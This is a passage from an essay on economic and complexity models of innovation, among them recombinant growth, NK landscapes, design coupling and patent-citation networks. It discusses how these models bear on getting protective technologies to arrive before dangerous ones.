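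People who want to change the order of two technologies often need to foresee only the protective technology, the dangerous one and some of the steps to each, rather than everything that will become possible. People sometimes foresee a technology very early, as Swedenborg did with the flying machine. They cannot plan in this way for a hazard they do not foresee, although a broad defence such as a universal vaccine may still help against it.

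Unforeseen steps are a bigger problem for delaying an invention than for accelerating one. People need to know only one working route to bring P forward, but a block on every known route to H can fail if there is another that nobody foresaw. Accelerating P can also have unforeseen effects, since its arrival puts further inventions within reach and some of them may be dangerous.

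## Recombinant growth: new ideas from combinations of old ones

The TAP equation counts combinations as if trying them cost nothing. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Weitzman (1998) had already built a model in which trying them costs money. Recombination means making a new idea or product by combining existing ones. Weitzman compared it to an agricultural research station crossing existing plants to get better varieties. He also gave the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as a light-bulb filament with the rest of his apparatus before one worked. Other people could then combine the bulb with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

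### More pairs than anyone can test

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, illustrates Weitzman's argument with numbers. A hundred ideas form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If people test every pair and 1% prove useful, they gain 49 ideas, rounding down. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried. Repeating the calculation gives these totals:

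| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

If each test costs $1 million, the American economy's 2020 output of about $21 trillion would pay for 21 million tests if all of it went to research. Round 6 would take about 7.5% of that output, but round 7 would take more than seven times the whole of it. Through round 6, people can test every pair they have, so only the supply of ideas limits how fast research can go. From round 7 on, the limit is how many tests people can afford.

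In Weitzman's own version, the chance that a candidate idea succeeds depends on how much people spend on it. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write the number of new useful ideas as

H × π(sY/H),

where H is the number of candidates, Y is the economy's output, s is the share of output that goes to research, and π is the probability of success at a given level of spending per candidate. With no spending π is zero, and extra money raises it by less and less.

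As an invented example, suppose π(x) = x/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars, and the research budget is $100 million. A hundred candidates get $1 million each, and half of them succeed, which gives 50 new ideas. A thousand candidates give about 91, and ten thousand give 99. The number of new ideas never exceeds 100, however many candidates there are. But doubling the budget with ten thousand candidates raises the number from 99 to 196.

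When spending is small, a candidate idea's chance of success is almost proportional to the amount spent on it. If ten times as many candidates share the same budget, each has about a tenth of the chance, so the expected number of successes stays about the same. Weitzman therefore concluded that the ultimate limit to growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not the supply of potential ideas. Growth settles at a steady percentage rate because new ideas raise output, which pays for more research.

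The steady rate depends on the odds staying the same. If ideas become harder to combine, growth in the model can stop, and if they become easier, it can become infinite. Tsur and Zemel add that an economy that starts with too little capital may stagnate because research never becomes worth paying for.

### The best of many draws

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found it "disappointing and puzzling" that combinations end up mattering so little in Weitzman's model. His alternative accounts for how good each idea is. For example, people valued the light bulb because it was better than a candle, not because it gave them a second source of light.

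Jones treats ideas as recipes. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. Most are bad, like "chicken ice cream", a phrase attributed to the economist George Akerlof. The quality of each recipe is a random draw from a thin-tailed distribution, in which very high values are extremely rare, as they are for human height. People use only the best recipe they have found.

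After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Suppose the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). The best value, Z, then lies roughly where e^(−Z) = 1/K, so Z is about ln K. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, the best of which has a quality of about 6.9. Twenty make about a million, and the best has a quality of about 13.9. Going from ten ingredients to twenty therefore doubles the best quality while multiplying the number of recipes by about a thousand. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. With a normal distribution, that quality grows by 1% a year.

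If the number of recipes grew by a fixed percentage a year, ln K would rise by the same amount each year, so percentage growth would fall towards zero. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum avoided this by assuming a thick tail, in which huge improvements are much less rare. Kortum's model implies that the flow of valuable new ideas is constant, while Jones's implies that it rises. American patent grants rose over a long period to reach 390,000 in 2019, and the number of academic papers grew by 3% to 4% a year from 1970 to 2020. These figures favour Jones's model, though he warns that the meaning of a patent has changed over time.

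Jones's model is weakest in explaining how researchers could evaluate so many recipes, since the thirty-first ingredient alone adds about a billion. Jones suggests that perhaps only the good ideas take time, just as chess players find strong moves without examining every line. If each recipe needed a paid test, as in Weitzman's model, growth would slow. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether people can recognise a promising combination without paying to test each one. Even in Jones's model, progress depends on how many ingredients researchers can process, and therefore on the number of researchers.

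Jones also notes that the smartphone could not have come before electricity, radio and semiconductors. He accounts for such prerequisites by requiring researchers to evaluate ingredients in a specific order. This requirement doesn't change the growth rate in his model, so the growth rate, like the TAP equation, gives no information about the order.

### Patents and medicines

Testing whether invention works by combination requires identifying what inventors combine. For this, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, used the codes with which the US Patent Office classifies the technologies responsible for an invention's novelty. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test physical properties. Of all American patents from 1790 to 2010, 77% have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents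 had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

Throughout the period, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes, and the rest reused an old one. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations kept pace with the number of patents. Youn and colleagues conclude that, in a mature system, inventors rely almost entirely on existing technologies.

Part of the slowdown may come from how patents are classified. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit, so a code's first appearance can be much earlier than its creation. The scheme has about 161,000 codes, and about 150,000 of them had already appeared by the late nineteenth century, so only about 11,000 could appear later, however inventive people were. The steady 60% is stronger evidence than the slowdown, though it also depends on how finely examiners divide technologies.

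The codes form nearly 13 billion pairs, far more than the number of patents, so inventors can't have tried most of them. This fits Weitzman's argument but does not establish it, because most of the untried pairs may be useless, like the espresso-making toothbrushes that Youn and colleagues mention. Youn and colleagues find that inventors reuse combinations far more often than they would by searching at random. About half of recent multi-code patents combine technologies from a single broad class. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a celebrated breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

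Medicines have more natural building blocks in functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms that help determine how a molecule behaves. Software can identify the groups in a drug from its structure. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) used these groups to classify patented anti-allergic drugs, including many that never reached the market. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug had, and as a recombination if it puts known groups together for the first time. From 1990 to 2010, 79% of new drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel. The share of novel drugs fell over time.

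Novel drugs were worth more, however. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new groups raised the company's share price more and received more citations from later patents. This makes sense if a new group is a shared precursor of many later drugs, so counting drugs understates the importance of new groups.

Teng also built a model of the industry and estimated that without recombination, growth would fall by 80% at first and eventually to zero. In the model, rewarding novelty raises growth only temporarily, whereas rewarding recombination raises it permanently. These results depend on the assumption that a newly found group is increasingly likely to be one that another firm already has. If chemists kept finding new groups at a steady rate, the long-run advantage of recombination would be smaller. The counts of actual drugs don't depend on this assumption, but they cover only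 one type of medicine.

### New mixtures and replacements

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, object that breakthroughs often replace a dominant idea instead of combining it with others. A combined microwave oven and television would be new, but nobody would give up either appliance for it. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, by contrast, cited only seven works, all standard mathematics and logic, but it was revolutionary because it gave logic a new foundation in mechanical procedures.

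To test the idea, they compared two measures across 41 million scientific papers from 1965 to 2024. Novelty is high when a paper cites journals that are seldom cited together. Disruption is high when later papers cite it instead of the works it built on. The two measures are negatively correlated in every field and period examined, for both large and small teams. Novel papers attract attention quickly, but disruptive papers have more lasting influence.

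The finding is good evidence against the assumption that broader mixing brings more breakthroughs. It does not refute recombination itself, because a combination can be new without being unusual. Turing, for example, combined ideas from neighbouring fields. The finding is also only weak evidence against Jones's model, in which people drop the old recipe as soon as they find a better one. Citations are also an imperfect guide to whether people replace one technology with another.

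A safer substitute for a dangerous technology has to do the same job well enough for people to switch, so a funder who rewards unusual combinations may get many new products but none that replaces the dangerous technology.

### Cocoa, cayenne and the order of components

The number of things people can make also depends on the order in which they acquire components. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, using 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools, and English words made from the letters of the alphabet. They define a component's usefulness as the number of products containing it that people can make with the components they have.

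Cayenne is more useful than cocoa in a kitchen with many ingredients, but less useful in one with few. With all 381 ingredients, a cook can make 7,950 recipes that contain cayenne and 4,801 that contain cocoa. With a third of the ingredients, chosen at random, the cook can make only about 0.5% of the cayenne recipes (roughly 40) and 1.8% of the cocoa recipes (roughly 86).

Cayenne recipes have 10.6 ingredients on average and cocoa recipes only 7.2, so a small kitchen is less likely to have everything a cayenne recipe needs. It has both ingredients of a two-ingredient recipe about once in nine times, but all the ingredients of a ten-ingredient recipe less than once in 50,000. Components that need many partners are therefore of little use at first and gain the most as the collection grows.

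Fink and colleagues use this to forecast. If the number of components grows by a factor of x, the number of possible products that have c components and include a given one grows by a factor of about x^(c−1). Suppose one ingredient now appears in ten possible recipes with two ingredients each, and another appears in three possible recipes with four ingredients each. If the number of ingredients triples, the first will appear in about 10 × 3 = 30 recipes and the second in about 3 × 27 = 81.

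A short-sighted strategy is to acquire whichever component is most useful now, and a far-sighted one is to acquire those that will be most useful later. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy yields about twice as many products at first, but the far-sighted one later leads by the same factor. For software, the short-sighted strategy yields about ten times as many products early on, before the far-sighted one overtakes it. For words, the two strategies hardly differ, because the letters that are useful in a small set are nearly the same as those that are useful in the full alphabet. In an earlier version of the paper, Fink and colleagues note that start-ups may have to be short-sighted because they cannot survive long without a product.

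Once people have every component, they can make the same products regardless of the order in which they acquired the components. The order affects only what they can make before then, which is what matters to someone who wants protection to come first.

These calculations use existing lists of products and do not trace how cooks or firms acquired anything. In the model, every component is available from the start, so no component is a prerequisite for another, and no product becomes a component of another. Real inventors have less freedom to choose the order and know less about which products are possible.

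### Directing a limited capacity

If Weitzman is right about the limit, people who direct research can change the order of inventions without changing any prerequisites. In round 7 of the example, even an economy that spent everything on research would need more than seven years to test all 153 million pairs. A protective technology tested in the first year could therefore arrive about six years before a dangerous one tested in the last. People don't have this choice in the earlier rounds, when they can test everything at once. It arises in the later rounds, when many inventions have slack simply because nobody has tested them yet.

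How much a funder can speed up new combinations depends on how easily people recognise good ones. If inventors can do so easily, as Jones supposes, they will usually take up the valuable combinations soon, and extra money will bring them about only slightly sooner. Simultaneous discoveries fit this view. If inventors can't tell which combinations are good, valuable ones may go untried for a long time, but funders will find them just as hard to pick out. Funders therefore have the most influence over combinations that experts can recognise as promising but that bring little profit, probably including some protective technologies.

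Better tools for choosing among combinations could also affect the order of progress. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models the use of AI to predict which combinations are worth testing, which some companies were already doing with drug molecules. If such tools work better in some fields than in others, they will speed up those fields more and may change which invention comes first. Agrawal and colleagues also note that the discoveries people can make later depend on the path they have taken.

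Early choices of components matter because a laboratory that already has most of the components of a vaccine needs fewer steps to make it. Teng finds that firms with more functional groups tend to recombine the ones they know. But an early start doesn't guarantee lasting dominance, since Youn and colleagues find that older technology codes are not systematically used more often than newer ones.

Under the far-sighted strategy, a dangerous product counts the same as a useful one. Anyone who used the strategy to develop protective technologies first would therefore have to favour components that dangerous technologies don't need.

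## NK landscapes: search when the parts of a design affect one another

An engineer who has every component of a machine may still fail to make it work well, because changing one component can alter how the others perform. The strength of this effect, called coupling, varies widely. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives two examples. A new heating element in a coffee maker has little effect on the other parts, but in semiconductors, an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change silicon's electrical resistance by a factor of more than 10,000.

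Kauffman's NK model, which he developed for biology, shows how interactions between parts affect the search for better designs. A design has N components, each in state 0 or 1. Each component contributes an amount between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each combination of its own state and the states of K other components. The value of the design is the average of these contributions. A designer changes one component at a time and keeps a change only if the value rises.

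### Three components, with and without coupling

In a design with three components, A, B and C, 110 means that A and B are in state 1 and C is in state 0. The table gives invented contributions of A, B and C, in that order, first with no coupling (K = 0) and then with maximum coupling (K = 2).

| Design | Contributions, K = 0 | Value, K = 0 | Contributions, K = 2 | Value, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
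| 000 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 001 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 101 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 111 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 |

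With K = 0, the better state for each component doesn't depend on the states of the others. It is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A designer can start from any design, improve the components in any order, and reach the best design, 110, in at most three changes.

With K = 2, the best design is 111. A designer who starts at 000 never reaches it, because changing any one part lowers the value. A design like 000, which no single change can improve, is called a local optimum. From 100, the outcome depends on which part the designer tries changing first. Changing A leads to 000, where the search stops, while changing B leads to 110 and then to 111.

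When K is as large as possible (N − 1), changing any component gives every component a new random contribution, so each design's value is independent of the others. A design is a local optimum if it is better than all N of its neighbours, the designs that differ from it by one change. The probability of this is 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of local optima among the 2^N designs is 2^N/(N + 1). That is two for three components, about 93 for ten and nearly 50,000 for twenty.

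All eight designs in the table use the same three components, so they have the same prerequisites. A dependency graph would show 111 as available from the start, even though someone improving 000 step by step would never find it. Coupling can therefore create slack for an invention whose prerequisites are all available.

### How far to search

The designer at 000 can escape by changing A and B together, which raises the value to 0.7, and then changing C. But changing several components at once leaves more designs to choose from. A design with ten components has 10 neighbours that differ in one component, 45 that differ in two and 252 that differ in five.

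*Optimal search on a technology landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, 2000) studies how a firm's present technology limits its search for improvements. The landscape is the set of all designs, with each design's value as its height, so local optima are peaks. In the model, the firm sets a reservation price for each possible technology, which is the value the firm's best design so far would have to reach before testing that technology stopped being worth the cost.

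*Landscapes* (Lobo and Macready, 1999) finds that a firm with a poor or average design should search among very different designs, while a firm with a good one should search among similar ones. Unless the parts are very strongly coupled, similar designs have similar values. The value of a very different design is nearly a random draw, which is likely to beat a poor design but not a good one.

Daniel Levinthal applied the model to whole firms in 1997, treating a firm's policies as its components. Firms that start with different policies climb different peaks, so they can stay different even if they face the same market. When the market changes, firms whose policies are tightly coupled are more likely to fail, because adjusting one policy at a time may not lead them to a good new position.

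### Testing the model on patents

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson tested the model on real inventions in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). They measured coupling using the patent codes that Youn and colleagues later counted. For each code, they divided the number of other codes that appeared with it on earlier patents by the number of earlier patents that had it. A high ratio suggests that the technology combines easily with others. A patent's interdependence score is one divided by the average ratio of its codes. If a code appears on 100 earlier patents with 50 different partners, its ratio is 0.5, and a patent with only such codes scores 2. With five partners instead of 50, the score is 20.

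They found that later patents cited inventions with intermediate interdependence most often. Similarly, in Kauffman's simulations, a little coupling leads to better designs than none, and a lot leads to worse ones. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, suggest that both extremes do badly because too much coupling makes inventors spend their effort on the interactions between parts, while too little leaves them fewer designs to explore.

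This is only indirect evidence about coupling. A patent code may have few partners because its parts interfere with others, or because specialists in that field seldom look outside it. Patent codes also record which pieces of knowledge an invention combines, whereas engineers call two components related if changing one affects the other, a distinction made in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*. *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* builds its measure from more than 1.93 million patents, but even a sample that large does not show directly how parts affect one another.

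Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, notes that earlier tests gave mixed results. He compared the model's full set of predictions with patent data and found an imperfect fit, but a better one than researchers had expected. He also used the common patent measures, so K remains hard to observe.

The random contributions are a more basic weakness. *Pseudo-NK* argues that researchers adapted the model badly from biology. Real components obey physical laws, and people who understand those laws can predict some interactions without testing them. *Science as a map in technological search* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2004) argues that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, steers them away from fruitless ones and encourages them to persist after failures. For example, the Lord Corporation tried to make dampers from fluids that thicken in an electric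 field until one of its engineers calculated that even the best such fluid would be impractical. The company switched to fluids that respond to a magnetic field, and these worked.

The inkjet printer was hard to develop partly because the chemistry of the ink, the layout of the heating resistors and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected one another. Lord Kelvin published the basic concept in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions of dollars on it, but their printers were fragile and unreliable. John Vaught, a technician at Hewlett-Packard, finally found a combination that worked. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes this success to an understanding of superheated liquids, though by its own account Vaught made the first breakthrough before his colleagues consulted the physics journals. Ichiro Endo at Canon invented the inkjet independently, so the delay may have come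 partly from a missing prerequisite and not only from coupling.

### Why costs fall more slowly in coupled designs

Coupling also affects how fast a technology gets cheaper. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a design as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components, including itself, so d is 1 in a design without coupling. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

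1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise return to the old ones.

After a large number of attempts t, the cost of the whole design is roughly proportional to t^(−1/(γd)), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ and d are both 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If γ is still 1 but d is 3, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only about 21%. The number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

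Coupling slows improvement because each attempt changes several costs at once and succeeds only if their total falls. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each component now costs 0.1. A lone component has a 10% chance of improving on its next draw. Three coupled components need new costs that sum to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6, or 0.45%. Once costs have halved, the lone component's chance of improving has also halved, but the chance for the three coupled components has fallen to an eighth of what it was.

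A reduction of about 20% per doubling is common in practice and is also Sandberg's figure for solar panels. This agreement only weakly supports the model, because γ and d can be chosen to fit almost any rate.

In real designs, some components affect more components than others. A component can get cheaper when someone changes it or any component that affects it, and how fast its cost falls depends on the easiest of these changes. The component whose cost falls most slowly eventually becomes a bottleneck that accounts for most of the total cost, so making other components cheaper then makes little difference. The total cost falls steadily if many components are equally slow to improve, but if there is only one such bottleneck, it stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly.

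In the model, inventors make random attempts and never change which parts affect which. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. They also point out that γ is hard to measure separately, which makes the model hard to test.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction in 27 fields of technology, whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. They found a published design structure matrix, a grid engineers use to record which components affect which, for only one field with a known rate of improvement. They therefore counted six words and word roots that often signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents per field. Fields with fewer of these words improved faster. The inverse of the word count had a correlation of 0.56 with the rate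 of improvement and accounted for about 31% of the variation in rates.

The result supports the model, but the measure is crude. It puts CT and MRI scanners among the least coupled technologies, which is surprising for such intricate machines. Inventors in a slow-moving field may also mention more problems in their patents simply because the field has more unsolved ones.

### Modularity and what it costs

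Designers can reduce coupling through modularity, which means dividing a design into parts that meet at fixed interfaces, so that each part can be changed separately. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon explained the advantage with a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when the watchmaker is interrupted. The first builds each watch in a single assembly, while the second builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while the second finishes a group in about nine attempts out of ten. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between them.

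The same division makes a better design easier to find. If ten components all affect one another, finding the best design for certain means testing all 1,024 combinations. If they form two modules of five that don't affect each other, designers can find the best version of each module separately and combine them. Each module has 32 versions, so this takes 64 tests.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) describes how designers achieve this. The designers first settle the decisions that would otherwise make the modules depend on one another, such as the shape of a connector, and make them rules that everyone follows. Separate teams can then change anything inside their own modules. Standard interfaces like these let people build a personal computer from monitors, processors and disk drives by different makers.

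The rules also exclude some designs, possibly including the best ones. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing quote a passage that describes this as "declaring some parts of the design space to be out of bounds". For years, Sun Microsystems' workstations, which used standard processors, were slower than Apollo Computer's customised machines. But Apollo could not keep up its pace of innovation, and Sun eventually overtook it. Rivals can also copy a modular product more easily, because its components are simple to combine.

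Physics limits how far designers can reduce the coupling between parts. Basnet and Magee summarise the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with high-power machines. To transmit power efficiently, a machine's connected parts have to match one another, so changing one may require changing the next. High power also produces heat and other side effects that reach distant parts. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can deliberately mismatch components to isolate them. Designers therefore have some choice over coupling, but much more in chips than in jet engines.

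### Coupling and the order of two technologies

Lowering the coupling in a protective technology may speed up its development more than a larger budget would. Suppose the technology has to become ten times cheaper before people will use it. In McNerney and colleagues' model, with γ equal to 1, this takes about 1,000 times as many attempts if the coupling, d, is 3, but only 100 times as many if d is 2. Reducing d by one therefore saves as much time as a tenfold increase in the rate of attempts. But the redesign takes time, and if the dangerous technology uses the same modules, its cost will also fall faster.

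Coupling also matters for safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself. They are easiest to add when the rest of the design can stay unchanged, just as a capability is easiest to remove from an AI model when the rest of the model can stay unchanged. Carbon capture does not fully meet this condition because the equipment takes heat and electricity from the coal plant, which reduces the plant's output.

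## Measuring dependencies between technologies

To choose which steps to speed up or block, people need to know which technologies depend on which. Nobody has a complete dependency graph of real technologies. Researchers have tried to reconstruct parts of one from patents, trade statistics and the history of inventions, but none of these sources lists prerequisites directly.

### From citations to a network

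A patent cites earlier patents relevant to its claims. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, used these citations to measure how much each field of technology draws on the others. Their data cover 9.83 million American patents from 1836 to 2017, with more than 91 million citations, in about 650 fields. If a patent belongs to two fields, half of each citation counts toward each field.

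Researchers have calculated how each field's patents divide their citations among all fields, including their own, for every year since 1947. Suppose battery patents make 1,000 citations in a year, of which 600 go to other battery patents, 300 to chemistry and 100 to vehicles. The battery field's weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These weights change slowly. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) found a correlation above 0.9 between the weights of one decade and those of the next. *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (Kim and Magee, 2017) found that knowledge flows grow mostly between fields that are already linked.

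Individual patents form a graph without loops, because a patent can cite only earlier ones. Fields form loops, since battery patents cite vehicle patents and vice versa. A network of fields therefore can't be a dependency graph. *Technology networks* examines sets of fields that sustain one another through such loops. Early in the data, fields in these sets had about twice as many patent applications on average as the rest, and by 2011 they had ten times as many. Mutual support may have caused this gap, but a field with many patents also has more chances to form links.

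### Fields that grow together

Fields tend to grow faster when the fields they cite are growing faster. Pichler and colleagues found this over periods of one, five and ten years. When they redirected each field's citation links at random, the correlation fell to about zero. A boom that raised patenting equally in every field could not explain the difference between the real and random links, though a boom limited to related fields could.

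They then fitted a model to the data up to 2002, used it to predict the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with standard forecasts, which extrapolate each field from its own past. The network forecast's error was on average about 20 percentage points lower than the standard forecast's (for example, 40% instead of 60%). The difference rose to 28 points when they also gave the model the actual future growth of each field's neighbours.

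The second forecast uses information from later years, so nobody could have made it in 2002. The first is a genuine forecast, and it beat the standard forecast in 63% of fields but was significantly worse in 18%. Part of the gain may come from averaging, since combining a field's trend with those of its neighbours makes a noisy forecast steadier even if the field doesn't depend on them.

Acemoglu and colleagues have better evidence about direction, because they predict a field's patents only from earlier patents in other fields. They call the fields that a given field cites "upstream" and the fields that cite it "downstream". Using 1.8 million patents, they measured how often each field cited patents from every other field in each of the ten years after those patents. If an upstream patent receives an average of 0.1 citations from a downstream field seven years later, then 1,000 upstream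 patents from 1990 add 100 patents to the number expected in the downstream field in 1997.

Using citation patterns from before 1995, this method explains 55% of the variation in patenting among 36 broad fields from 1995 to 2004. That figure overstates how well the method predicts patenting, because large fields tend to stay large. After Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's usual size and the changes common to all fields, the method explained 14%. With these adjustments, a 10% rise in expected patenting was associated with a rise of about 8.5% in actual patenting. For narrower classes of patent, the rise was only 3% to 4%.

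For example, coatings had about as many patents as nuclear and X-ray technology in the decade from 1975. About a quarter of the coatings patents' citations to other fields were to a group of miscellaneous chemicals, while a similar share of those from nuclear and X-ray patents were to electrical measurement. Patenting then grew much faster in the chemicals group than in electrical measurement, and after 1995 it grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

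Two fields might also grow together because customers in the downstream field demand inventions from the upstream one, in which case downstream growth should predict upstream patents. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this and found that the upstream fields matter most. But their results disappear when they leave out all the computer and communication fields, so much of the pattern may come from one very large boom in those fields.

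They also found that most of the influence on a class of patents comes from its ten most important upstream classes, out of nearly 500. Someone who wants to speed up a field therefore has fairly few other fields to consider. Because of the delays, research in those upstream fields has to start years in advance.

### Speeding up one of two linked fields

Pichler and colleagues' model also gives an estimate of how much of the benefit leaks when someone speeds up one field. Take two fields that each make a share w of their citations to themselves and the rest to each other. Once growth has settled at a steady rate, the model gives

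g₁ = αλ₁ + β[wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂]

g₂ = αλ₂ + β[wg₂ + (1 − w)g₁].

Here g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of knowledge in the two fields, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the growth rates of their research effort. The number α measures how strongly new knowledge depends on research effort, and β measures how strongly it depends on existing knowledge.

In their example, α, β and w are all 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in field 1 and 5% in field 2. Someone then doubles the growth rate in field 1 to 4%. The table compares the result with the result for two fields that cite only themselves.

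| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without links, before | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Without links, after | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| With links, before | 2.75% | 4.25% | 1.5 points |
| With links, after | 4.25% | 4.75% | 0.5 points |

With links, field 2 gains half a point even though its research effort is unchanged. The gap between the fields narrows by only one point, compared with two without links.

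Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the general result:

g₂ − g₁ = α(λ₂ − λ₁) / [1 − β(2w − 1)].

The denominator is positive whenever β is below 1, so the field whose research effort grows faster always gains knowledge at a faster rate. Links between the fields reduce this difference by an amount that depends on β, but never reverse it. If β is 0.9, the denominator is 0.1 for fields that cite only themselves and 1 for fields that cite each other as often as themselves. The same difference in research effort therefore produces a difference in growth ten times as large when the fields are separate.

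The second equation also implies that field 2 gains β(1 − w)/(1 − βw) points for every point that field 1 gains. In the example this is a third of a point. Real fields mostly cite themselves, so w is usually above 0.5, but field 2's gain can still be large. If w is 0.8 and β is 0.9, field 2 gains about 0.64 points for every point that field 1 gains.

Pichler and colleagues estimate that β is between 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten. The true value may be lower, because they compare a field's growth with that of its neighbours in the same period and adjust for differences between fields, but not for changes over time that affect every field. If a new law or an economic boom raises patenting everywhere, their estimate wrongly includes some of the rise as the neighbours' influence. The test with random links does not remove this problem, because it compares fields within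 the same period, whereas the estimate of β also uses changes over time. If such changes have inflated the estimate, research in one field contributes less to growth in others than the estimate implies.

The formula also assumes that each field draws equally on the other. If field 2 instead cites only itself, doubling the growth of research effort in field 1 raises field 1's growth from 3% to about 4.3%, while field 2's stays at 5%. Real links are often lopsided. For example, patents on computer peripherals draw more on computer communications than the reverse. To speed up protection alone, a funder would look for a protective field that draws on the dangerous field but contributes little to it.

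Even an accurate estimate for a whole field would not give the date of any single invention. The 650 fields average about 15,000 patents each, and one field can include both protective and dangerous inventions.

### What countries export together

Trade statistics cover products that people already make and sell. *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) maps 775 of these products according to which countries export them. It counts a country as an exporter of a product only if the product makes up a larger share of that country's exports than of world trade.

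Suppose 20 countries export shirts, 10 export coats and 8 export both. Then 80% of coat exporters also export shirts, but only 40% of shirt exporters also export coats. Hidalgo and colleagues take the smaller figure, 0.4, as the proximity of the two products. Most products are far apart, with 65% of pairs below 0.2. Machinery, metal products and chemicals form a dense core, while most farm products, garments and minerals lie further out.

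Countries tend to start exporting products that are close to those they already export. If a country's closest existing export had a proximity of 0.8 to a new product, the country had about a 15% chance of becoming an exporter of that product within five years. At a proximity of 0.1, it had almost no chance. In a simulation where countries could move only to products with a proximity above 0.6, South Korea reached the core in four rounds, while Chile spread very slowly. With a threshold of 0.65, Chile could not move at all.

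*The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009) interprets proximity as a sign that two products need similar capabilities. For example, different kinds of fresh fruit need cold storage, but oil needs pipelines. Co-export is therefore some evidence of a shared precursor. But countries may also export two products together because they have the right climate, cheap labour or suitable laws.

Proximity can't show which product has to come first, because it is the same in both directions. The two original percentages can hint at the order. If nearly all coat exporters make shirts but few shirt exporters make coats, shirts may be a step towards coats. *How the Taxonomy of Products Drives the Economic Development of Countries* (2014) looks for such steps in the history of exports. It finds that most countries follow recurring paths, and suggests that some steps are mandatory. Those steps may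 just be the cheapest way forward.

All of these products already existed somewhere, so the data describe how countries catch up. A latecomer can buy machines and hire experts, which lets it skip steps that the first inventors had to take. For example, a country can start exporting mobile phones without ever having made a telegraph. The product space may help predict which countries will soon be able to make a dangerous product, but it is poor evidence about whether someone could have invented a protective product before the dangerous one.

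### A history built by hand

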